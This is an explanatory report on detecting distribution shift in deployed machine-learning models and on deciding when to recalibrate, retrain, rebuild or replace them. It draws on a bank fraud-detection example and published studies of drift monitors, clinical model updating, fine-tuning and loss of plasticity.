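In the fraud example, fraudulent type A payments score worst because the network gives them only a 0.1 probability of fraud. They used to make up 8% of all payments, so each one gets a p-value between 0 and 0.08. Legitimate type A payments score best, and each one gets a p-value between 0.28 and 1.

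**Betting.** An imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. Each result multiplies the fortune by

1 + e(p − 0.5)

where e is −1 for a bet on small p-values, +1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the bet, so the game is fair. If the fraud rate for type A rises to 0.7, small p-values become common. A gambler who bets on them multiplies the fortune by about 1.46 at every missed type A fraud, and by 0.86 on average at every legitimate type A payment. The fortune typically passes 100 after about 21 labelled payments. WATCH takes somewhat longer because it spreads the fortune over all three bets, having no way to know in advance which will pay.

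**Raising an alarm.** The monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches a threshold c. In a fair game,

P(the fortune ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

A monitor with a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This is because gamblers who start a fair game with a fortune of 1 still have 1 on average at any later time. If more than 1% of them could reach 100 and stop there, the average would be above 1.

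In this form, the monitor reacts to any change in the joint distribution. If type B grew to 70% of payments, the classifier would make more mistakes and the fortune would pass 100 after about 30 payments, even though the rule hadn't changed. Prinster and colleagues therefore give each calibration example an importance weight when they rank a new score. A small network estimates the weights by learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones. With the right weights, the p-values under covariate shift are uniform again and the fortune stops growing.

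A second monitor bets only on how unusual the inputs are, and so responds to changes in P(X) alone. When its fortune passes a set level, the main monitor starts using weights. The two together give a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, which the weights can handle |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept drift |
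| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |

The last diagnosis, extreme covariate shift, is the least reliable. If the new inputs lie outside the support of the old ones, no weights can make the calibration set resemble them, and the main monitor will probably raise an alarm. But both monitors can also raise alarms under label shift, or when the inputs and the rule change together. In hospitals in the spring of 2020, for example, both would probably have done so, and this diagnosis would have missed any concept drift. The third diagnosis can also be wrong if the input monitor is slower to react than the main one.

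In tests with neural networks on three tabular datasets, WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 to 190 examples. A method that directly tracks the error of the network's prediction intervals, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The unweighted version of the betting monitor was just as fast as WATCH, but the weights reduce needless alarms. When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images in a stream, the unweighted monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH did raise one when 70% of the images had the most severe brightening. All these shifts were artificial, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a live system.

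### What the 1% guarantee assumes

Early versions of the WATCH paper wrongly stated that the weighted p-values are independent for any joint distribution, provided the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. The third observation depends on the order of the first two, and a gambler who exploits this gains 8.3% on average from a bet that should be fair. The gambler's fortune can then grow even though nothing has changed, and the 1/c limit fails.

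The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Independent payments satisfy this condition even if their inputs have shifted, so the correction does not change the covariate-shift method or the experiments. Data with momentum may not satisfy it. In the regime-switching example, a run of frauds last month predicts more frauds than the same number spread over the past year.

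The 1% limit is also only approximate for WATCH in practice. Once weighting starts, the method compares every new example with the same fixed calibration set, so an unrepresentative set distorts all later p-values in the same direction. The guarantee then holds only if the calibration scores match the true distribution exactly, which requires an infinitely large set, and if the estimated weights are correct. If the weights are poor, the main monitor can raise an alarm about a covariate shift that better weights would have handled.

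*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in betting on input scores. If new examples join the calibration set, shifted data gradually fill it and make later examples look normal. Keeping the set fixed avoids this, and a small charge on every bet can compensate if the set is unrepresentative. But the charge reduces the gambler's fortune before a shift, and the gambler has to win back the loss afterward, which delays detection. In one simulation, an existing monitor of this kind detected a shift after 24 examples when it occurred at the start, and after 216 when it followed 4,000 unshifted examples.

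Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial fortune among many gamblers who start at different times, so those who have not yet started lose nothing. After 8,000 clean images, this monitor detected corrupted ones within 51 images, compared with 245 for the older method. They also prove that for any monitor with a fixed limit on its lifetime chance of a false alarm, the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift.

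A bank can avoid that slowdown by accepting occasional false alarms. WATCH has a second mode that guarantees only that, on average, at least c examples pass before a false alarm. In the experiments, this mode reduced the average delay on one dataset from 116 examples to 102. With c set at 20,000, a bank that labels 10,000 payments a month could get a false alarm every two months on average.

### Models that seem to age without drift

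An older study suggested that models can deteriorate even when no drift is visible. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four types of model, including a neural network, on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They simulated 20,000 deployments, training each model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. For each test they calculated

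relative error = mean squared error after the delay / mean squared error at deployment

Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset. In one case, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. They concluded that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain.

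That conclusion is too strong. A frozen model's expected error can rise only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes, whether or not anyone can see the change. The study excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, but it did not test for changes in P(X) or P(Y|X), and both can change while a graph of Y stays smooth. Ordinary covariate shift could explain the contrast between the two models, since models that agree on familiar inputs can differ widely on new ones.

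The 91% figure is hard to interpret for other reasons. Vela and colleagues do not say how large or consistent a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. The 128 pairs are also far from independent, because they include 15 US airports that share the same storms and 11 large American companies that share the same stock market. Share prices account for about a third of the pairs, and they tend to move outside the range of the training data, as a random walk does. The study is still good evidence that a model's accuracy at deployment does not show how long it will last, and that people should measure how long each model lasts separately.

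### Whether drift detection is a well-defined task

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that it is not. A detector compares windows of data, and each window blends all the distributions that occurred during it. Suppose a quantity has a mean that rises steadily from 0 to 10. Wherever an analyst splits the period, the averages of the two parts differ by only 5. Short windows at the two ends would come closer to the true difference but contain fewer examples. Choosing the right windows requires knowing how the data changed, which is what the detector is meant to show. In real streams, analysts also have no list of true drifts to check the alarms against.

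Researchers often judge a detector instead by whether it makes a classifier more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that higher accuracy doesn't show the detector found any drift. In many streams, successive labels tend to be the same, so a classifier that restarts often and learns from the latest examples does well for that reason alone. They compared 22 methods on 11 streams of real or partly real data. The table includes results for Electricity, a popular benchmark for predicting whether a price will rise or fall.

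| Method | Accuracy on Electricity | Median rank on 11 streams |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 22 |
| Naive Bayes, no detector | 76.3% | 17 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4% | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, restarted every 60 examples | 86.3% | 12 |
| Naive Bayes with D3 | 86.6% | 9 |
| Random forest, regularly retrained on all data | 78.2% | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 2 |

DDM appeared to improve naive Bayes by six percentage points, but the result was still worse than repeating the last label, which involves no learning. Restarting on a fixed schedule also did better than DDM, and D3, which uses only the inputs, did slightly better still. The adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that uses detectors to determine when to replace a tree, was the most consistent method. But a similar online forest without detectors ranked third, so the type of classifier seems to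 matter more than the detector.

The two online forests also had the advantage of learning from each label immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues limited them to updating as often as two ordinary forests that retrained at fixed intervals, an ordinary forest had the highest accuracy on each of the 11 streams. On eight streams, it was the one that kept all its old data.

These results are evidence against using accuracy to validate detectors, but "ill-posed" is too strong for detection in general. Whether two particular windows come from the same distribution is a well-defined question, and it can be tested with a known rate of false alarms. The test does not determine which windows to compare or whether the difference matters. The experiments also did not include neural networks, which take longer to train than naive Bayes and lose more from a needless restart. They also provided each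 true label immediately after the prediction, whereas a bank that waits weeks to find out which payments were fraudulent cannot predict by repeating the latest label, because it does not have it yet.

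## Recalibrating, retraining, rebuilding or replacing the algorithm

Once the bank has confirmed a change, it has to decide how much of its model to update. A larger update can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labelled data and can make the model worse if there is too little.

### What each update estimates anew

Medical statisticians have compared updates of different sizes in detail, mostly for logistic regression. This simple model adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability:

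z = c + b₁x₁ + … + b_q x_q

P(event) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Recalibration keeps the old weights and replaces z with a + sz, where a is called the intercept and s the slope. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, distinguish recalibration from revision, which estimates the individual weights again, and extension, which also adds inputs. Revision is retraining in the terms used here, and extension is a form of rebuilding. For a model with two classes and q inputs, the updates require these quantities of new estimates:

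| Update | What the new data determine | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept recalibration | a, with s fixed at 1 | 1 |
| Intercept and slope recalibration | a and s | 2 |
| Retraining | every weight and the constant | q + 1 |
| Rebuilding with m extra inputs | the same, plus a weight for each new input | q + m + 1 |

Algorithm replacement has no place on this scale, because it changes how the model will learn from all later data.

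Intercept recalibration multiplies the odds of fraud by e^a for every payment. Label shift does the same, so the right intercept fully corrects for it. An intercept alone is not enough if P(fraud|A) rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the rate for type B stays at 0.6. The best-fitting intercept matches the overall fraud rate of 36%, but it gives type A a probability of 0.25 and type B one of 0.82. Adding a slope fixes both probabilities, with a = 0.21 and s = 0.48, because there are only two rates to match. A real network handles thousands of payment types, and an intercept and slope cannot correct thousands of fraud rates that have changed separately.

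Recalibration always keeps the ranking of cases if there are two classes and the slope is positive. With more classes it can change the ranking, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, because their version lets the odds of each class depend on the old odds of all the others. That version needs k(k − 1) parameters for k classes, or 999,000 for a network with 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling, which uses a single slope for all classes, needs only one.

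### Closed testing

If the bank simply chose the update that fitted the new data best, it would always choose the largest, which has the most numbers to adjust. Closed testing is a procedure for finding the smallest update that fits almost as well. Vergouwe and colleagues developed it for two classes, and Van Calster and colleagues extended it to more. It starts by refitting the whole model to the new data, then compares the refitted model with simpler ones:

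1. Compare it with the original model. If the refitted model is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with intercept recalibration. If it is not significantly better, recalibrate the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with intercept and slope recalibration. If it is not significantly better, recalibrate both. If it is, use the refitted model.

Each comparison uses the statistic

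2 × (log-likelihood of the refitted model − log-likelihood of the simpler model)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the full set of observed answers. The threshold for significance rises with the number of extra parameters estimated in the refitted model. For two classes, this number is q + 1, q and q − 1 in the three steps. If the original model is still correct, the procedure updates it only when the first test gives a false alarm, so the chance of a needless update stays at the chosen level, usually 5%.

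The procedure can still stop too early, so it may select a small update only because the sample is small. Suppose P(fraud|A) has risen to 0.3 and the bank has 40 labelled payments in which frauds occurred at exactly the true rates. The first statistic is about 9.8, above its threshold of 6.0, so the bank rejects the original model. The second is about 2.5, below its threshold of 3.8, so the bank recalibrates the intercept and ends up with the wrong probability of 0.82 for type B. With 200 payments, the second statistic would be about 12 and the bank would retrain. It would skip step 3 because, with one input, slope recalibration and retraining both estimate two numbers.

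Van Calster and colleagues applied closed testing to a model for pregnancies that doctors cannot locate on an ultrasound scan. The model predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb, or is ectopic (outside the womb). It was developed on data from only 197 women, of whom 12 had ectopic pregnancies. The researchers updated it with data from 1,422 later patients at the same hospital and, separately, from 873 patients at another. Recalibration greatly improved the predictions, but the procedure selected retraining, which required estimating eight numbers, compared with six for full recalibration. Even so, Van Calster and colleagues recommend retraining only when there are many cases of every outcome.

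### Lung transplants

Transplant authorities in the United States use a model that predicts one-year survival to help decide who receives donor lungs. They introduced it in 2005 and updated it only in 2010 and 2015. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, simulated more frequent updates. They fitted a logistic regression to 2,853 patients from 2007–2009, then tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, updating it along the way and testing each version only on later patients.

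Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. A lower score is better. The calibration slope measures whether differences in predicted risk are the right size. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls towards 0 as the predictions become too extreme. The AUC here measures how well the predictions separate patients who died from patients who survived.

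| Strategy | Brier score | Calibration slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.791 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate the intercept every quarter | 0.113 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
| Closed testing every quarter | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.575 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.021 | 0.570 |
| Refit every two years on the latest two years | 0.114 | 0.570 | 0.601 |
| Refit every quarter on the latest two years | 0.113 | 0.761 | 0.602 |

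Recalibration suited this change well. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second, so the old model overstated risk, and lowering every patient's odds by the same factor corrected much of the error. Refitting never ranked patients better than the old weights did. With one quarter of data, the refitted model was no better than the unchanged one, and its calibration slope was 0.021, so differences in its predicted risks had almost no connection with real differences in risk.

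The last two rows show that the trouble came from using too little data in each update, rather than from updating too often. Refitting every quarter worked as well as recalibration once each update used two years of patient data.

All these gains are small in absolute terms. Assigning every patient the average risk of 13.2% would give a Brier score of 0.132 × 0.868, or about 0.115. The outdated model scored worse than this, and the recalibrated one only slightly better.

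### Why small samples favour small updates

A quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting had to estimate 15 numbers from them. A standard approximation for the resulting damage, measured as the increase in expected cross-entropy on new cases, is

cost of estimation ≈ p / (2n)

for p estimated numbers and n examples. With one quarter of data, this is about 0.016 for refitting and 0.001 for intercept recalibration. With two years of data, the cost of refitting falls to 0.002. Refitting is worthwhile only if the errors it removes by replacing outdated weights are larger than the extra cost of estimating new ones.

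The approximation probably makes refitting look better than it would be here. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), which is one of the model's risk factors, so those quarters' data contained no information about that factor's weight.

Closed testing did not fully protect against this problem. The quarterly version kept the existing model 12 times, recalibrated it seven times and refitted it five times, and the refits probably ruined its calibration slope. With two quarters of data per update, closed testing never selected refitting, and the slope was 0.754. The test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable with only four deaths per estimated parameter, which may be why it selected refitting when it had the least data.

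These figures come from a logistic regression, and the formula does not apply to a network with more weights than examples. How far training can move the weights matters instead, and that depends on the starting point, the length of training and any penalties. The general trade-off remains, and it is a reason to retrain only part of a network when new labels are scarce.

### When recalibration falls short

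Recalibration can't account for a new cause. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) simulated the arrival of a new treatment that doctors offered first to the oldest patients and then to younger ones. In the version with new patients every month, the outdated model predicted two to three times too many events by the later quarters. Quarterly recalibration still predicted about 30% to 40% too many, because it lowered the predicted risk for treated and untreated patients alike. Refitting the model with treatment as an added input, which this report calls rebuilding, gave predictions within about 2% of the actual number of events.

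Refitting needs enough patients of each kind. When doctors also offered the treatment to people with a certain illness, few patients had both the illness and the treatment. The researchers could refit the model in only 5% of simulated datasets in the first quarter of the treatment, and in 32% two quarters later. When refitting failed, they kept the previous model. On average, recalibration gave better-calibrated predictions than refitting.

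Bayesian updating is a compromise between the two. It treats the old weights as a starting belief and moves them only as far as the new data justify:

new weights ~ Normal(old weights, old uncertainty / ξ)

The forgetting factor ξ, set to 0.9 here, slightly increases the uncertainty at each update so that old data gradually count for less. This method did best in most of the simulations. In the scenario where nothing changed, every kind of update made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

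Tanner and colleagues also updated a model of deaths from COVID-19, using British health records of a million people. No method was best in every period. Recalibrating the model on data from August to October 2020 adapted it to a quiet period just before a new wave, and it then underestimated deaths the following winter by a factor of more than 20. The original model, from the first wave, was wrong by a factor of less than two. The refitted and Bayesian models were almost perfectly calibrated that winter, probably because they had gained regional infection rates as an input. In the next period they overestimated deaths by a factor of three, and the original model by a factor of about 1.6.

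### Retraining part of a network

An option between recalibrating a network and fully retraining it is to retrain a few layers and leave the rest unchanged. People commonly retrain the last layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether that is the right choice in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained image networks on a large dataset, then adapted them to a changed one by retraining either the whole network or a single block of layers on a small number of labelled images. The table gives the accuracy on new images from the changed dataset for four of their seven main tasks.

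| Change | Best part to retrain | No update | All layers | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, such as blurred ones | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| New subtypes of known classes | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Reversed class numbers (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8) | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Hair colour no longer correlated with sex | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

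A simplified model explains the first and third rows. Suppose each new input is a distorted version of an old one, x_new = Ax_old, where A is an invertible matrix. If the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix B, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion, and the later layers receive the same values as before. If the inputs stay the same but every correct answer is multiplied by t, multiplying the last layer's weights by t is enough. Retraining all the layers could find either solution, but with few examples it also changes layers that were already right.

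The best layer to retrain does not depend simply on whether P(X) or P(Y|X) has changed. Reversing the class numbers is concept drift, because the same picture now has a different label. The hair-colour task is covariate shift, like the earlier task with photographs of faces. Retraining the last layer works best for both reversed class numbers and hair colour. In the hair-colour task, the network has apparently already learned to represent hair colour and only has to stop relying on sex. When the class numbers are reversed, anyone who knew the new numbering could rename the outputs and would need no new labels.

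Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in two datasets with natural changes. For tissue images from a new hospital, where the lighting differed, retraining the earliest layer gave 95.6% accuracy and retraining everything gave 92.3%. For satellite pictures from other regions, retraining the last three blocks worked best, giving 44.9% compared with 38.9% for retraining everything.

The bank can find the best block by retraining each one separately and comparing the results on held-out new examples, which takes one training run per block. Another method needs only one run and sets each layer's learning rate according to the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This method matched or beat full retraining on all seven tasks, though it usually did worse than retraining only the best block. The advantage of partial retraining shrinks as labels accumulate, because with plenty of new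 data, restricting the update mainly limits what the network can learn.

### Continuing from old weights or starting afresh

A bank that retrains the whole network can start from the old weights, which is called a warm start, or from random ones. A warm start saves computing time, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can lower accuracy even when the training set includes all the old data and there has been no drift.

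They trained a network on a random half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, then continued on the full set. They compared it with a network trained on the full set from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but they differed on new images:

| Model and training method | From random weights | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
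| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Both halves came from the same distribution, so drift can't explain the gap. Logistic regression was barely affected, because its loss has no separate local minima where early training could leave it stuck. This is another reason to be cautious about applying the lung-transplant results to networks.

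Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap grew with every round. The accuracies in the table are low for CIFAR-10, partly because the networks were trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the images). The gap may be a different size in a well-tuned system.

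Ash and Adams propose a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each round of training, it multiplies every weight θ by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

θ ← λθ + noise

In a simple network with L layers and no constant terms, shrinking multiplies all the class scores by λ^L. The most likely class stays the same, but its predicted probability falls. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the gap between the fraud network's earlier scores of 2 and −1 shrinks from 3 to 0.65, and the probability of fraud falls from 95% to 66%. The loss on old examples rises, so they influence training again along with the new ones. In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as training from scratch and took much less time.

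Warm starts are often better than training from scratch when new labels are few. Ash and Adams trained networks on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. The old weights often helped when there was little new data and hurt when there was a lot, and the crossover point was hard to predict. Lee and colleagues' experiments used little new data, which is when old weights are most useful.

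### Loss of plasticity

Repeated updates can also make a network gradually lose its ability to learn, as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed. This is separate from catastrophic forgetting.

In one experiment, networks learned a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses. They reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. A bank that retrained its network every month would take about 167 years to retrain it 2,000 times.

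The other image experiment is closer to practice. A network started with five classes of CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time until it had all 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100, after only 19 additions, its accuracy was 5% lower.

In both experiments, Dohare and colleagues countered the loss of plasticity with their own method, continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every training step. It eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Shrink and perturb reduced it, and on the ImageNet tasks a penalty on large weights also worked well. Some popular techniques, including Adam and dropout, made the problem worse. Continual backpropagation is an example of algorithm replacement,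 since it changes every later training step.

### Whether gradual change avoids the problem

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that earlier experiments exaggerate how much networks lose their ability to learn, because the tasks change abruptly. In one test, a network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task replaced them with new random labels. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. They then made the changes gradual by first blending the old labels into equal probabilities for all classes, then blending those probabilities into the new labels. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with steps of 2% but declined with steps of 50%, though less than with abrupt changes.

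They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while an abrupt change can leave the old weights near a poor local minimum of the new loss. Their proof assumes that the loss curves upward around the current solution and that each change is a slight linear transformation of the weights, which real drift may not satisfy.

This is encouraging for a bank that faces incremental drift and wants to continue training from its old weights. But the evidence so far comes from small networks and artificial tasks, and gradual change does not seem to remove the warm-start gap. Ash and Adams found that gap even when images from a single distribution arrived in small batches. Experiments with random labels test only whether a network can still fit its training data. When Liu and Mou measured accuracy on new images, with the pixels rearranged for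 each task, even abrupt changes lowered it by only about ten percentage points over 100 tasks.

When change is abrupt, Liu and Mou also suggest imitating gradual change, for example by replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time. That might preserve plasticity, but after an abrupt concept drift the bank would be training the network on labels it knows to be wrong. The bank should therefore finish the transition before the network makes any real decisions.

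### Partial resets

Resetting all the weights restores plasticity but discards everything the network has learned. *FIRE* is a method for finding a better compromise. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix W with the closest matrix V that does not stretch or shrink its inputs:

minimise ‖W − V‖² subject to VᵀV = I

The solution is V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). It keeps the directions W had learned and sets all its stretching factors to 1, so that no direction dominates. The program approximates this by repeating a short calculation. In its basic form, the calculation turns a stretching factor s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A final rescaling keeps each layer's outputs at a suitable size.

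Han and colleagues first trained networks on 10% of an image dataset and then on all of it. In a second test, the data grew in ten stages. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the reset method FIRE did better than all the other methods, including shrink and perturb and continual backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, FIRE roughly matched the best alternatives, and DASH beat it in the first test. One reset took 0.06 seconds with FIRE and 69 seconds with DASH. Full resets caused a sharp drop in accuracy after each new batch of data, which matters if the network has to stay in service during training.

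Han and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of those and other web pages. A full reset never did better than continuing from the old weights, and FIRE did better than both. This fits the earlier experiments on monthly web pages, where continued training with replay also held up well. Han and colleagues assume in all their tests that the old data are still available.

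Lyle and colleagues leave the weights in place and temporarily raise the learning rate. Weights tend to grow during training, and in networks where only their relative sizes matter, the effective learning rate for gradient descent is

learning rate / ‖θ‖²

If the weights double in size, each training step has a quarter of its former effect. Raising the learning rate again lets new data overwrite old features, but the rate has to fall afterwards so that the network can settle on precise answers. A change detector that monitors the loss can trigger the increase.

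### Signs that retraining will not be enough

If a retrained network is no better than the old one on recent cases, the task may have become harder. But if investigators can easily explain the errors using information the network does not receive, such as the kind of card, the network has a **missing input**. A missing input can also make retraining work for a while and then fail again.

The bank has to add an output for a **missing class** if reviewers keep rejecting both available labels, or use one of them for cases that need different treatment.

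When **the meaning of the labels changes**, similar payments can have different labels depending on when reviewers judged them. Ordinary concept drift can have the same effect, so the bank should check whether the labelling instructions have changed. If they have, it should relabel the archive before training on it.

Finally, the **rule may change faster than the bank can retrain**. The typical sign is that each new network does well on its test data but has lost its advantage by the time it goes into service. A learner that updates continually removes the wait for the next training run, but not the wait for labels. If a type of fraud lasts three weeks and labels take 30 days, even a learner that updates instantly will only learn about frauds that have stopped. In that case the bank needs faster labels, or inputs that reveal the new pattern sooner. If the obstacle is slow training, replacing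 the algorithm can help, but the new one should include some protection against loss of plasticity.

### Matching the response to the change

The table lists, for each kind of change, the smallest response likely to work and what to do with the old data. If several changes occur together, the bank may need the responses from more than one row.

| Change | Response | Old data |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift towards inputs the network already handles well | Leave the model alone | Keep |
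| Covariate shift towards inputs it handles badly | Retrain with labelled examples of those inputs, or only the early layers if the inputs are distorted and labels are few | Keep |
| Label shift | Recalibrate using the new class rates; retrain if the network never learned a class that was rare | Keep |
| Concept drift that leaves the ranking of cases intact | Recalibrate, if the probabilities affect decisions | Keep for ranking, but not for current probabilities |
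| Abrupt concept drift that changes the ranking | Retrain | Discard only what contradicts the new rule |
| Incremental concept drift | Retrain regularly, or replace the algorithm with a continual learner if training is too slow | Use a recent window |
| Recurring concept drift | Switch between stored models, or rebuild with an input that identifies the current rule | Keep, sorted by period |
| Concept drift caused by an unrecorded variable | Rebuild with that variable as an input | Keep if the variable can be recovered |
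| New definition of the labels | Rebuild by relabelling old records, then train | Keep after relabelling |
| Nonstationary inputs with a fixed rule, such as a random walk | Rebuild with differenced inputs | Keep after the same transformation |
| Unfamiliar members of a known class | Retrain with labelled examples | Keep |
| A new class | Rebuild with another output, and replay old examples during training | Keep |
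| Outcomes that react to the model's predictions | Retrain on several past rounds, and check that the predictions settle down | Keep data from earlier models |

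## Deciding whether and when to retrain

Retraining can lower a network's error rate and still not be worthwhile. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) note that it uses computing, energy and experts' time, requires collecting and cleaning data, and carries the added risk of any new release. The bank has to weigh all this against the errors that a new network would avoid.

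### The break-even calculation

Retraining pays for itself if

(old error − new error) × cases per day × cost per error × days in use > cost of retraining

When P(fraud|A) jumps from 0.1 to 0.7, the old classifier's error rate is 0.64 and a retrained one's is 0.32. If the bank handles 1,000 payments a day and each error costs 2, retraining saves (0.64 − 0.32) × 1,000 × 2 = 640 a day. If retraining costs 5,000, the bank recovers that in about eight days. The table applies the same costs to other changes from earlier sections.

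| Change | Error now | Error after the update | Saving per day | Days to recover 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept drift, type A fraud rate 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 640 | 8 |
| Concept drift, type A fraud rate 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | never |
| Covariate shift, type B at 70% of payments | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | never |
| The same shift, but the network had learned the wrong answer for type B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 280 | 18 |
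| New class "scam", with a third output | 0.244 | 0.144 | 200 | 25 |

The last row is a rebuild, which would probably cost more than 5,000 and take longer to pay off.

The bank should estimate the benefit of retraining from the error that remains after any cheaper correction. In the label-shift example, retraining alone would save 172 a day by cutting the error from 10.6% to 2.0%. The correction formula saves the same amount at almost no cost, and retraining afterwards would save nothing more.

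The number of days in use is often the hardest part to estimate. Suppose the rise in type A fraud lasts 21 days, and the bank needs 14 of them to notice it, collect labels and train. The new network is then useful for only seven days and saves 4,480, less than it cost. Once the rise ends and P(fraud|A) returns to 0.1, the new network, which flags every payment, is wrong on 80% of them, compared with 16% for the old one. These errors cost the bank an extra 1,280 a day until someone restores the old network.

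If the rule changes steadily, each new network starts to fall behind as soon as it goes into service. Let r be the daily growth in the gap between its error and that of a freshly trained network. With N cases a day, a cost of e per error and a cost of C per retraining, a bank that retrains every T days pays on average

C/T + N e r T/2

a day for retraining and for the errors that an up-to-date network would have avoided. This is smallest at T = √(2C/(N e r)). If the gap grows by 0.001 a day, the bank should retrain about every 71 days. If retraining cost a quarter as much, the best interval would be half as long.

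### Forecasting what a new network would save

These calculations need the future error of the current network and of one that doesn't exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast both. They divide time into periods and write the total cost as

α × (number of retrainings) + Σ (error rate in each period)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. For a bank with 30,000 payments a month, α is 5,000/60,000, or about 0.083.

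The UPF method learns from records of how earlier models performed on later data. It uses a linear regression to predict a model's error from the date the model was trained, the date it is used, the time between the two, and the latest change in the average inputs. In the experiments, the regression started with only 21 past results. Because such forecasts are unreliable, UPF treats each future error rate as a random quantity centred on the forecast. It then calculates the distribution of total cost for retraining now and for keeping the current model, and retrains if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining.

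The choice of percentile can reverse the decision. Suppose the bank expects to pay 9,600 if it keeps the old network and 10,000 if it retrains, and that both forecasts follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation is 1,000 for the old network, whose decline is hard to predict, and 200 for a new one. Keeping the old network is cheaper at the 50th percentile, which here equals the average. But at the 95th percentile it costs about 11,200, compared with 10,300 for retraining, so a bank using that percentile would retrain. If the new network's performance were more uncertain than the old one's, the bank would keep the old network at the 95th percentile too.

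Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial datasets, with eight decisions in each trial. They compared it with drift detectors that trigger retraining, an earlier cost-based method called CARA, and the best possible schedule, which requires perfect knowledge of the future. The table gives results for the Electricity data.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
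|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN triggered the same number of retrainings at both retraining costs because drift detectors don't use cost as an input. UPF came close to the ideal when the cost was high. When the cost was low, UPF still did better than the other methods but retrained less than half as often as it should have.

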